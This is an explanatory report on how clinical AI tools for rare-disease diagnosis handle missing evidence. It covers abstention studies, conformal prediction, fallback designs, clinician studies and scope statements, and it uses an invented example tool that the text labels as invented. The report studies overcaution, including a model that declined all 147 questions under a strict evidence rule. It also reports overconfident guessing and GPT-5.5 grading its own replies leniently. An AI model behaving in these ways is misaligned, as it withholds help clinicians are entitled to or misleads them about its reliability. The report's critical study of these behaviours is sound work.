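### Three admissions of ignorance in 8,000 replies

*Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (Arzehgar, Varasteh Yazdi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on inborn errors of immunity, a group of more than 500 rare genetic disorders. The models received the records of 169 patients at one Iranian hospital and had to identify which of ten classes each patient's disorder belonged to. They were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025.

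Two of the four prompts allowed the answer "I don't know". Without search, the models answered those prompts about 8,100 times, counting repeated runs and both the short and full versions of each record. DeepSeek gave that answer three times, always about the same patient, and the other models never did, even though the best model's F1 score, weighted by class size, was only 43.4%.

That model, Gemini, also gave very consistent answers across repeated runs, with an agreement score of 0.98 (1 is perfect), so asking it again would not have exposed its errors.

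Search raised the best F1 score to 66.9%. Arzehgar and colleagues' basic search always gave the models three passages from a textbook and an expert classification, and their best version added a filter to remove uninformative ones. They conclude that the models are overconfident. Their figures strongly support the claim that the models tend to guess rather than answer "I don't know", but the researchers did not check whether stated confidence matched accuracy, for example whether answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time. They also marked "I don't know" as wrong, which would have lowered the score of a model that sensibly declined to answer.

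### Newer models with information missing

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested more recent models without search. On 300 exam questions, he removed either the right option or the description of the patient, and added an option for when the answer was not listed or there was not enough information. In 50 health conversations, he cut the second half of the user's last message. The table shows how often each model gave a confident answer anyway. Models from the other three companies judged the replies in the health conversations.

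| Model (2026) | Right option removed | Patient description removed | Half of message removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.7% | 22.3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 17.7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.3% | 8.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 12.7% | 33% |

Claude did worst on the exam questions and best in conversation, while Gemini's results were nearly the reverse. A model's caution on multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor predictor of its caution in free text, the format most doctors would use.

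The conversation figures are probably too low. In a sample of 50 replies, the judging models rated 66–84% as suitably cautious, but two independent clinicians accepted only 52% and 70%. GPT-5.5 rated its own replies especially leniently, and its failure rate was 14% when it was the only judge. Other errors could make the figures too high, because some questions were still answerable after the messages were shortened. Afrasyab, a physician at a Swedish company, found this in 14 of the 33 shortened messages he checked.

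### The case against refusing too often

Declining whenever the evidence is insufficient would also discard many right answers. The leading models in Joren and colleagues' study were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context, sometimes because they had learned the answer in training and sometimes because the text supplied a piece their training had not. On OGCaReBench, GPT-5.2 appears to have answered about half of the questions correctly even when given the wrong report. The share would probably be lower for an ultra-rare disease, since models learn less about these in training, but it would not be zero.

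When a patient's specialists have no more ideas, a suggestion with a small chance of being right can be worth checking. The model that linked *S1PR1* to one Boston patient's vitiligo relied partly on a single old paper, and a tool with a strict evidence rule would have withheld that lead. The argument is much weaker for treatment, where a wrong suggestion can do harm before anyone has tested it.

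Withholding an answer can also mislead clinicians. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when an AI tool withheld its prediction than when they had no tool, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A message explaining that the index contains no evidence might avoid this effect.

Systems may also refuse to answer for the wrong patients. When Jiang and colleagues used the gap to select their ranker's most reliable diagnoses, none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded features qualified. Yet the ranker was right for 19.4% of them, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven features. The gap grows as doctors record more features, so this rule would endorse almost no diagnoses made at a first appointment.

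When the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested declined to answer, they were usually right to, and a prompt encouraging caution made them abstain more often without many more mistaken refusals. Rayeed and colleagues' instruction did more harm, lowering correct answers by 6.3 points on pages that named the disease.

Newer models may well have become better at declining. Their failure rates on Afrasyab's exam questions were 8–22%, compared with near-total failure on MediQ a year earlier, but the questions were different and his prompt invited the models to decline. He also tested no older models. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give models from 2024 and late 2026 the same rare-disease questions, with the relevant papers deleted from the index.

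## Designing and testing a fallback for out-of-scope cases

A tool that refuses more often withholds some right answers as well as wrong ones, so its builders have to decide when it should endorse its first diagnosis and what it should show otherwise. They can do this in four steps: work out whether the accuracy they want is possible, check whether the index holds relevant evidence, check whether the first diagnosis is right, and choose a fallback for cases that fail.

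### Whether the target is possible

Suppose a hospital wants a tool to endorse its first diagnosis for 100 of every 1,000 ultra-rare patients, and wants at least half of those diagnoses to be right. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the eight small models that Jiang and colleagues tested, ranks the right disease first for only 46 in 1,000 ultra-rare patients. Even if its confidence scores identified all 46, the other 54 endorsed diagnoses would be wrong.

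If *p* is Recall@1 and *c* is the answer rate, selective accuracy cannot exceed min(1, *p*/*c*). At a 10% answer rate, Llama's Recall@1 of 4.6% gives a ceiling of 46%. Recalibrating the scores cannot raise this ceiling, because it changes which answers the tool accepts but not the answers themselves.

| System, on ultra-rare patients | Recall@1 | Ceiling at a 10% answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models (2024–2025) | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% |
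| OpenBioLLM-70B (2024) | 6.7% | 67% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (2025) | 7.6% | 76% |
| Exomiser, features only | 13.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), reasoning on | 22.4% | 100% |

If a tool fails this test, its builders can use a more accurate model, endorse fewer cases or accept a lower target. They can also make a weaker claim, such as that the right disease is among the first five. Using Recall@5 instead of Recall@1 raises Llama's ceiling to 84% and leaves only four of the eight small models unable to reach 50%.

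A tool can pass the test and still miss the target. If Llama endorses only 2–3% of cases, its accuracy on them could in principle be as high as 100%, but it was right in only about 11% of the cases it was most confident about.

*p* must also be estimated from patients like those the fallback is for. A tool with a Recall@1 of 40% on less-rare diseases and 4% on ultra-rare ones would score 22% on an even mixture of the two. It would pass easily, although it could never reach 50% on the ultra-rare half.

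### Whether the index holds evidence

Builders need one signal for whether the index holds relevant evidence and another for whether the leading answer is right. The gap between the top two scores can't serve as both, because it discards information about how well the index fits the patient. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a similar split in language models with 2–8 billion parameters. The models' ordinary confidence showed whether an attempted answer was right, but not whether the question had an answer. Their internal activations contained much of the missing information, but a hospital using a commercial model usually cannot read them.

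The simplest way to flag an out-of-scope case is to look up the leading candidate in the audit table. If the published evidence for that disease comes from two brothers, the tool can display that fact. The lookup doesn't help when the patient's disease is missing from the index, because the neighbouring diseases that the search returns may all be well documented. For those cases, builders need to measure how well the patient fits any disease in the index, corrected for the length of the feature list.

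A second call to a language model can also judge the retrieved passages before the tool writes an answer, as in the study by Joren and colleagues. The model should be told to check whether the passages describe patients with this particular disease, since models most often guess when given a page about the wider disease family. Builders should compare the model's judgments with human labels. One of the prompts printed in the Joren paper swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" documents. This may be only a typing error, but a tool with the same error would approve the answers it should stop.

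*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) offers a useful template for testing such a judge. It pairs each of 1,000 questions with four different sets of five passages:

- The supportive set contains the answer.
- The degraded set keeps three useful passages and fills the other two places with passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- The missing set has no answer in it.
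- The misleading set has one passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one, among four that do not contain an answer.

The model should answer when given the supportive or degraded set of passages and abstain when given any of the others. For a rare-disease tool, builders could make the misleading set by swapping in a closely related disease. They should not expect any judge to catch every false passage, because when only one paper exists on a disease, no other paper can contradict it.

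A strict evidence rule can also stop a tool from answering questions it could get right. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model told to answer only from the retrieved text. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined in all 147 runs. Without any passages, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, though its instructions also differed, so the comparison is not exact. The questions were about famous people, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. A model would know much less about an ultra-rare disease, so declining would lose far fewer correct answers. Still, builders can let the model offer a diagnosis from memory, labeled as unsupported by the index.

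### Whether the leading answer is right

Jiang and colleagues measured how well several signals pick out correct first answers. These results are for ultra-rare patients at a 10% answer rate.

| System and signal | Right among all cases | Right among endorsed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, gap between top two scores | 13.3% | 29.0% |
| Exomiser, top score | 13.3% | 0–4.3% |
| Exomiser, its own p-value | 13.3% | 7.5% |
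| Jiang and colleagues' ranker, gap | 25.4% | 81.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues' ranker, top score | 25.4% | 45.8% |
| The same ranker, gap, strict leakage correction | 5.2% | 12.3% |

Exomiser's gap more than doubled its accuracy, but about 67 of the 94 endorsed answers were still wrong. That is an accuracy of about 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.7% to 42.7%. A specialist might use such a signal to decide which cases to look at first, but it is too weak to act on without review.

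The ranker's 81.0% looks much better but could be lower in practice. It falls to 64.6% if each disease counts equally, and to about 50–57% if the tool endorses a quarter of cases instead of a tenth. It also depends on thorough records. In a sample where 82.8% of the ranker's endorsed answers were right, removing the most distinctive 30% of each patient's features lowered this to 62.4%, and removing half lowered it to 39.8%. Because of leakage, the true figure probably lies between the 12.3% under the strict correction and the 81.0% under the mild one.

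For the large 2026 models, stated confidence was about as good a signal as the ranker's gap when ties in confidence were resolved in the model's favour. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's most confident answers were then right 76–79% of the time, compared with 76% for answers chosen by the gap. But many patients had identical confidence scores, and with random tie-breaking only one of the three DeepSeek configurations still reached 50%. The model's confidence was also less robust to incomplete records. With 30% of the distinctive features missing, its most confident answers were right only 21.5% of the time, even under a looser marking rule.

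Which signal works better can depend on the units of the score, so builders have to choose it using patients whose diagnoses are known. With LIRICAL's likelihood ratios, the gap was slightly better than the top score at identifying right answers (by 0.056 in AUROC), but it was much worse with LIRICAL's probabilities (by 0.281). Builders should report the signal's accuracy on different patients from those used to choose it and set its threshold, because a threshold tuned on a small group will usually look better on that group than on new patients.

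### Why guarantees fail for the rarest diseases

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a list of possible answers with a promised chance of including the correct one. Suppose builders have 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses whose data they did not use for training. They use the tool to score how poorly each patient's true disease fits, then sort the scores from best fit to worst. For a 90% chance, the 90th score becomes the threshold. The tool then lists every disease that fits a new patient at least that well.

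If new patients come from the same mixture as the first 99, the list will contain the right disease at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its lists will be longer. With *n* calibration patients and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Conformal prediction guarantees how often its lists of possible diagnoses include the right one, but only on average over all patients, so good results on common diseases can offset failures on rare ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this with skin images. The lists met the guaranteed rate overall, but they exceeded it for ordinary moles and fell short for every other condition, including melanoma. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration groups. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal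 Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that at a hospital with an unlucky calibration group, the lists may include the right diagnosis much less often.

Setting a separate threshold for each disease would solve the first problem if there were enough patients. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum as 1/α − 1, where α is the allowed error rate, or nine patients per disease for a 90% guarantee. With fewer patients, the list would have to contain every possible disease to meet the guarantee, which would mean 8,553 entries for Jiang and colleagues' ranker. Even with nine patients, the threshold is unreliable because it is the worst of the nine scores, and there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the resulting lists would include the right disease for fewer than 80% of future patients.

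*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) proposes pooling classes with similar score distributions. This often helps when each class has limited data, but a disease with no calibration patients has no scores to compare. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) estimate a threshold for such classes from the classifier's internal weights, which show how close a class lies to others it could be confused with. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, this raised the hit rate of the worst class without calibration data by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0), but it gave no improvement on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs in which many species have few images. The method also needs a classifier with a fixed output for each class, so it would not work directly with a language model that writes disease names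 as free text.

A similar procedure can guarantee a maximum error rate among endorsed diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues calculated how many calibration patients their ranker would need if they accepted a 10% risk that the guarantee would fail.

| Promised accuracy | Endorsed cases needed | Ultra-rare patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 20 | about 200 |
| 70% | about 50 | about 500 |
| 80% | about 2,660 | about 26,600 |

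The number in the last row is so large because the ranker's measured accuracy on endorsed cases was 81.0%, and showing that this is above 80% requires detecting a one-point difference. The usual approximation gives 1.28² × 0.81 × 0.19 / 0.01², or about 2,500 endorsed cases, close to their figure. Since the tool endorses only one patient in ten, the builders need ten times as many patients. The Phenopacket Store, which took curators years to assemble, has 4,780 patients with ultra-rare diseases. A tool whose true accuracy was well above 80% would need far fewer.

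These totals also assume that every patient provides independent information, but patients with the same disease tend to be diagnosed correctly or incorrectly together. Jiang and colleagues estimated that their sample of 939 ultra-rare patients provided only as much information as 268–322 independent patients, so the required sample could be about three times as large.

More patients would still not guarantee the result for a disease absent from calibration, because the guarantee assumes that calibration patients and new patients are interchangeable. The scores for known diseases don't show how a new one will behave. When Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on diseases it had not seen, it failed in 11–44% of trials, instead of at most 10%. It also exceeded that limit when they divided patients at random (13–23%), so unseen diseases are not the only cause. The result for unseen diseases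 is the relevant one because every hospital will meet diseases that were not in its calibration group.

### Choosing what to show instead

The best fallback depends on why the tool should not endorse its first answer.

| What the checks find | Fallback | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The leading diseases are close relatives | Name the disease group | The group may include different patterns of inheritance |
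| The leading diseases are unrelated | Show a longer list | The right disease may not be on it |
| The index has only a few patients with the disease | Show the case reports and the number of patients and families | A striking report may carry too much weight |
| Nothing in the index fits well | Explain the gap and suggest a referral | The doctor may take it as reassurance |

A broader disease group is often easier to identify than a numbered subtype. Groza and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 for diagnoses, then counted "developmental and epileptic encephalopathy" as correct for a patient with form 4 or form 11. They report that accepting broader groups "improved recall across the board", but they do not give the size of the gain in the main text.

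Without a limit on breadth, a tool could always be right by naming a very broad group of diseases. Chen and colleagues, who built RaDaR, accepted a group only if it had fewer than ten disorders below it in Orphanet's classification. For a patient with long-chain 3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency, an inherited disorder of fat metabolism, they accepted "3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency" but not "metabolic disease with cataract". The same rule could stop a tool from naming a group too broad to guide testing when it falls back from a specific diagnosis.

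Even when a tool names only a narrow group of diseases, it can mislead a family about inheritance. Jiang and colleagues examined 58 wrong diagnoses that their ranker had endorsed. In 15 of them (25.9%), the wrong disease and the right one shared a gene or belonged to the same Orphanet disorder, so the suggestion would probably have led to a useful test. (The paper's ethics statement reports that 73.0% of these errors pointed to the right gene, but its detailed count is four out of 58.) In seven of the 15, however, one disease was dominant and the other recessive. For example, the ranker chose the dominant form of Robinow syndrome for a patient with the recessive form. A genetic panel could still find the cause, but parents who relied on the suggested diagnosis would misjudge the risk to their next child. A tool that names a group should therefore state that the inheritance pattern is uncertain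 until a test identifies the gene.

How much it helps to list more candidate diseases depends on the tool. For patients with ultra-rare diseases, listing five candidates instead of one raised Exomiser's score from 13% to 28%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only from 22.4% to 26.6%. Builders should measure this on their own system before deciding how many diseases to display.

When the index holds only a few patients, the tool can show the reports directly. For the invented four-year-old girl, it might display a summary of the closest match, one report of two brothers with seizures, short stature and hearing loss but normal head size, and link to it. Her doctor can then judge how similar her case is.

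If nothing fits, the doctor usually needs to consult a person or a database outside the tool. Orphanet keeps a directory of expert centres. Besides GeneMatcher, the doctor could try PhenomeCentral, a matching service that can compare patients by their HPO terms. The tool can save the specialist some work by listing the features it searched for, the date of the index and the diseases it considered. For a treatment question, referral should come earlier, because a wrong drug can do harm that an extra name on a diagnostic list usually cannot.

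### Testing with missing, new and invented diseases

An ordinary test set contains only answerable cases, so builders have to create unanswerable ones. Each way of doing this leaves something out.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove diseases from the index | The response when a search cannot find the right disease | The model may still know the disease from training |
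| Hold out whole diseases from training and calibration | Whether accuracy and thresholds carry over to unfamiliar diseases | A general model may have read about them before the builders started |
| Use diseases described after the model's cut-off | The response to something neither the model nor the index has seen | Cases are few, and early reports may predate the official description |
| Ask about invented diseases | Whether the tool accepts a false premise | The response to a real patient whose disease nobody has described |

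Removing diseases from the literature the tool searches is the easiest test to run at scale, and builders can use the same patients before and after. They need to delete every synonym and subtype, along with reviews that mention the disease. If the tool still names the disease correctly, they should check its citations, because it may have attached an irrelevant paper to an answer drawn from its training data.

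Holding out diseases tests a threshold more strictly than holding out patients, but the test can still be too easy if closely related diseases remain in the training data. For example, if builders hold out form 4 of a syndrome but keep form 11, the training data still includes most of the clinical picture. They could make the test harder by holding out the whole family of related diseases.

Newly described diseases give the most realistic test, if the builders turn off live search and use an index from before the descriptions appeared. Orphanet adds about 123 disorders a year, so a test six months after the cut-off would have only about 60 available, most of them with very few patients. It is also hard to be sure that the model's training data did not include a preprint or conference abstract about them.

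*CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, comes close to an invented-disease test. It includes fabricated but plausible questions, questions on which every option is wrong, and questions whose right answer is "none of the above". Builders could ask similar questions about the treatment of a made-up syndrome, after a clinician checks that it does not exist under another name. A tool may pass only because a search for the name returns nothing, and an empty result is easier to recognise than a real disease with two loosely related papers. Builders should also keep the invented names private, since chatbots used the bixonimania preprints, which were meant to test them, as a source.

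These tests cannot measure performance on a single disease with only a handful of patients. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, even a method that had seen the answers could not show an improvement on the worst class. Builders will therefore usually have to pool test cases from diseases with similar amounts of published literature.

The results should report answerable and unanswerable cases separately, as *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) does with its "Answerable-Unanswerable Confusion Matrix". For example, builders could test a phenotype ranker on 200 patients after removing the diseases that 100 of them have from the list it can return.

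| Result | Disease in the index | Disease removed |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed and right | 30 | 0 |
| Endorsed and wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Not endorsed, though the first answer was right | 15 | 0 |
| Not endorsed, and the first answer was wrong | 35 | 60 |

Selective accuracy is 60% on the answerable cases alone. The tool needlessly refused to endorse 15 of its 45 right answers, or one in three. It also endorsed a diagnosis for 40% of patients whose disease was missing from the index. If one in ten of a hospital's patients had such a disease, selective accuracy would fall to about 55%, and if half did, it would fall to 33%. Reporting only the 60% would assume that every patient's disease is in the index.

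For a tool with fallbacks, builders should also count right and wrong disease groups separately and record how often a longer list contains the right disease. If the tool uses a language model, they should count right answers that none of the retrieved passages support. Builders may want to keep these answers, but the answers come from the model's training and don't show that the search worked.

### How clinicians respond to withheld and wrong answers

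Most calculations of selective accuracy assume that when a tool withholds its answer, doctors do as well as they would without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause separately or together. The clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the rest, half saw all the AI's predictions, while the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction that was likely to be wrong.

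| Treatment decisions on the conditions the AI mostly got wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw wrong predictions. The results for diagnoses were similar. Clinicians made these errors even though they first had to confirm that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. They did not test either explanation.

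The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory and the groups also differed in age and profession. Respiratory failure is common and the AI considered only three causes, so the size of the effect may be different for rare diseases. The result is still a good reason to avoid a blank space or a bare "no result". Builders could instead display a message that the index has no patient with this combination of features and that this does not make a genetic disease less likely. They would need to test that wording on doctors too, because Jabbour and colleagues tried only one message.

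Jiang and colleagues propose a milder form of withholding, in which the doctor always sees the full list of candidates and only the mark of confidence is missing. That preserves useful suggestions, but doctors could misread a missing mark.

Two studies of rare diseases looked at what happens when doctors see an AI's suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis alone, then saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and then read its reasoning. Less-experienced physicians improved after seeing the list, but specialists did not improve significantly.

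When the right disease was missing from the model's list, the physicians' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse (odds ratio 45.9, 95% interval 6.2 to 5,868). Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong output can mislead doctors, but they counted unchanged answers together with worse ones. A doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis has little reason to change to the right one if it isn't on the list. The result clearly shows that such a list did not help, but it is weak evidence that the list did harm. Reading the model's reasoning made no difference, so a fallback should not rely on doctors spotting errors in a written explanation.

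The RaDaR trial by Chen and colleagues gives clearer evidence of both benefit and risk. They randomly assigned 84 physicians, 76 of whom finished, to diagnose five rare-disease cases with internet search alone or with search plus RaDaR. Accuracy was 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with RaDaR, and the time per case was about the same. However, physicians reported high confidence in 27.1% of their wrong diagnoses with search alone and 65.9% with RaDaR. Multiplying these by the error rates suggests that confident mistakes rose from about 20% of all cases to 33%, even though there were fewer mistakes overall. The confidence analysis was exploratory and does not show how many of the mistakes came from RaDaR's own suggestions.

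Some patients may also be less likely than others to get an answer with a mark of confidence. Jiang and colleagues' ranker endorsed an answer for 24.6% of patients with more than 15 recorded features, but for none of the 217 with only one or two. This puts patients at a disadvantage if their clinic does not record features in detail. Correcting the scores for the number and kind of features recorded would reduce this bias, but the best correction lowered accuracy among endorsed ultra-rare cases from 81.0% to 70.7%. Builders could instead ask the doctor for more features before withholding an endorsement, and report the answer rate separately for patients with short and long feature lists.

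## Reporting the limits honestly

A hospital that did not take part in testing a tool knows only what the developer publishes about it. If the developer publishes only one accuracy figure and a count of diseases, a doctor cannot tell whether to trust an answer about a disease with two known patients, even if both numbers are correct.

### Pooled and tiered figures

Suppose 90% of a tool's queries concern well-documented diseases, on which it is right 80% of the time. The other 10% concern diseases with very little literature, on which it is right 5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5%, or 72.5%. If it got every query about the little-documented diseases wrong, its accuracy would still be 72%, so readers cannot tell from the average whether the tool works on these diseases at all.

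In a referral clinic where 60% of patients have a sparsely documented disease, the same tool would be right only 35% of the time. A purchaser could work that out from the two separate figures but not from the 72.5%.

Pooled figures from research can mislead in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues report an average Recall@1 of 43.3%, with a 95% interval of 35.1–51.6%. The interval shows how precisely they estimated the average, but a purchaser could easily take it as the range to expect. Judging from the variation between studies that they report, a new test could plausibly score anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

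The choice of patients explains some of that range. The best result for a model working alone was 64.5% on the Chinese Rare Disease List, where only 1.7% of diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. RareSeek, a model trained on one institution's records, scored 68.4% on data from that institution and 39.2% on RareBench. Other hospitals would learn little about what to expect if a developer published only the 68.4% figure.

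Tiered figures are less reliable for the rarest diseases, because those tiers usually contain few test cases. A tool that makes no errors in 30 cases could still have an error rate of about 10%, because a tool with that rate would make no errors in 30 cases 4% of the time. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, so it takes about 300 cases without an error to show that the rate is probably below 1%. A claim of "no errors on ultra-rare diseases" therefore needs the number of cases beside it.

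### What to include

A scope statement should begin with the tool's intended use and users. Without a stated use, a doctor may ask the tool which seizure drug to prescribe when it was tested only on diagnosis. The statement should name the users because a geneticist may treat five suggested diseases as leads to check, while a parent may read the first as a diagnosis.

The statement should also list the diseases the tool can return and those on which the developers tested it. The abstract of the CliniqIR paper, for example, doesn't mention the system's cut-off of 100 PubMed abstracts per diagnosis. Abdullahi and colleagues report it in their methods section. They also explain there that, before scoring, they removed from CliniqIR's answers any condition that was not the correct diagnosis for any patient in the test. In their example, the test contains only lymphoma, coronary artery disease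 and gastroenteritis, so a suggestion of heart attack would be removed. This made the comparison with other classifiers fairer, but a doctor using the tool would not have the list of possible answers and would see the wrong suggestions too.

Without the index date, a doctor cannot tell whether a search found nothing because nobody had described the disease or because the developers had not added the paper that described it. The model's version also matters, because replacing the language model may improve the answers but make the old confidence threshold useless. The published scores would then no longer describe the product.

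Developers should report the refusal rate alongside accuracy, because a tool could reach 100% accuracy by endorsing only three diagnoses in 100 patients. They should give both figures for each literature tier, along with the number of diseases in that tier. They should also state how many diseases they never tested, since readers may otherwise assume the results apply to the whole list.

The list of known failures is the hardest item to complete before release, because some failures appear only in use. Hospitals can help by recording the answers their doctors reject. In a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval, for example, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinicians' reviews raised this to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Without a record of both decisions, nobody could have calculated that the reviewers reversed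 more than half of the cases that the AI did not approve.

Finally, the statement should describe what the tool does when it lacks evidence. Doctors who don't know this may take a missing answer as reassurance, as some clinicians may have done in Jabbour and colleagues' study of withheld predictions.

### A scope statement for an invented tool

Fernlea is an invented diagnostic tool, and its results are also invented. Its developers advertise that it "covers over 7,000 rare diseases". Their scope statement might look like this.

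| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Fernlea 2.1, with one fixed language model released in June 2026 |
| Intended use | Suggesting rare diseases for a doctor to consider, based on at least three recorded features |
| Intended users | Clinical geneticists and hospital paediatricians |
| Not intended for | Choosing treatment, predicting the course of a disease, ruling out a disease, or use by patients without a doctor |
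| Disease list | 6,527 disorders in Orphanet's July 2025 release |
| Index | English-language case reports, in full where the licence allows and otherwise as abstracts; updated 1 September 2026 |
| Test patients | 1,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses from four hospitals; none appears in a report in the index |
| Never tested | 6,187 of the 6,527 disorders, including all rare cancers |
| Known failures | Confuses dominant and recessive forms of a disease; often prefers the best-known disease in a family; misses patients whose disease has a new name |
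| When evidence is missing | Withholds its endorsement, gives the index date, lists the features searched and links to Orphanet's directory of expert centres |

The second half of the page gives the results by tier. "Withheld" is the share of patients for whom Fernlea did not endorse its first answer.

| Patients in index | Disorders on list | Disorders tested | Test patients | Withheld (95% interval) | Right among endorsed (95% interval) |
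|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,480 | 55 | 60 | 80% (68–89%) | 0 of 12: 0% (0–26%) |
| 1–4 | 1,610 | 61 | 80 | 75% (64–84%) | 6 of 20: 30% (12–54%) |
| 5–9 | 890 | 34 | 60 | 70% (57–81%) | 9 of 18: 50% (26–74%) |
| 10–49 | 1,420 | 88 | 200 | 50% (43–57%) | 70 of 100: 70% (60–79%) |
| 50 or more | 1,127 | 102 | 600 | 30% (26–34%) | 357 of 420: 85% (81–88%) |

Overall, 442 of the 570 endorsed answers were right, so the developers could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 78%. But nearly three-quarters of those answers came from the top tier, which contains only 17% of the disorders. The most important result for the bottom tier is that Fernlea endorsed a diagnosis for one patient in five when the index held no patients with the right disease.

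The intervals are somewhat too narrow because many of the test patients share a disorder, so their results are not independent.

The advertised figure of 7,000 turns out to include 683 subtypes as well as the 6,527 disorders. A precise version of the claim is only a little longer:

"Fernlea can name 6,527 rare disorders. On 1 September 2026, its index held at least one published patient for 5,047 of them and at least five for 3,437. We have tested it on 340 of these disorders."

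"Covers" could refer to any of these four numbers, and the developers had chosen a fifth that was larger than all of them.

### Wording inside the answers

Few doctors will have the scope statement open when they use the tool, so each answer also has to make clear how much evidence supports it. Most importantly, when a search finds nothing, the answer should read "No published case found in this index" rather than "This does not occur." The second claim covers every patient with the disease, and a handful of case reports can almost never support it.

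A tool might find no report of hearing loss in a disease for several reasons. The index may have no papers on the disease, or the papers it has may not mention hearing. Doctors may also have tested some patients and found normal hearing. Only this last case is evidence against hearing loss, and the evidence is weak if only two patients were tested.

| What the tool found | Misleading wording | Better wording |
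|---|---|---|
| Five patients; doctors tested the hearing of two, and it was normal | Hearing loss does not occur | Hearing was normal in both patients tested; three others have no recorded test |
| Two affected brothers | Hearing loss: 100% | Hearing loss in 2 of 2 patients, from one family |
| Drug trials only in the non-malignant form of a tumour | This drug shrinks the tumour | No patients with the malignant form found; the evidence comes from the non-malignant form |
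| No matching papers | There is no evidence for this treatment | No published case found in this index, updated 1 September 2026 |

The tool should show patient counts beside the claims they support. A doctor who sees only "based on 12 papers" at the top of the page can't know that just one patient received the drug. For each claim, the tool can show how many patients had the finding, how many were checked for it and how many families were involved, with a link to the reports. It should take these numbers from the index's records, because a language model can get them wrong when it writes them as part of its answer.

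### How people read such statements

There is little direct evidence on how patients with rare diseases understand these messages. Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *An Underexplored Frontier*, found only 12 studies of language models for rare-disease patient education and communication. All 12 used ChatGPT, and nine used patient-centred question sets, such as lists of common questions. Eight measured accuracy, but only one explored how well the communication worked. So a developer can't assume that patients will understand a message just because doctors have judged it accurate.

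Research on other medical information suggests giving risks as numbers instead of words. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, described the side effects of statins to 120 patients who took them. Those told that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect put its likelihood at 18% on average, while those given the actual figure, 0.04%, put it at 2.1%, which was still far too high. A tool that calls a complication "rare" because only one published patient had it could cause the same confusion.

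Wording also affects whether people follow an AI system's answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The participants were members of the public, so doctors may respond differently. The result still suggests that developers should test the exact wording they plan to use, because two messages with nearly the same meaning can have different effects.

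*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports that giving a numerical range for figures in news and official statistics lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. If this holds for medical tools, developers who worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust the whole product should lose less trust by writing "6 of 20 right" than "accuracy may vary".

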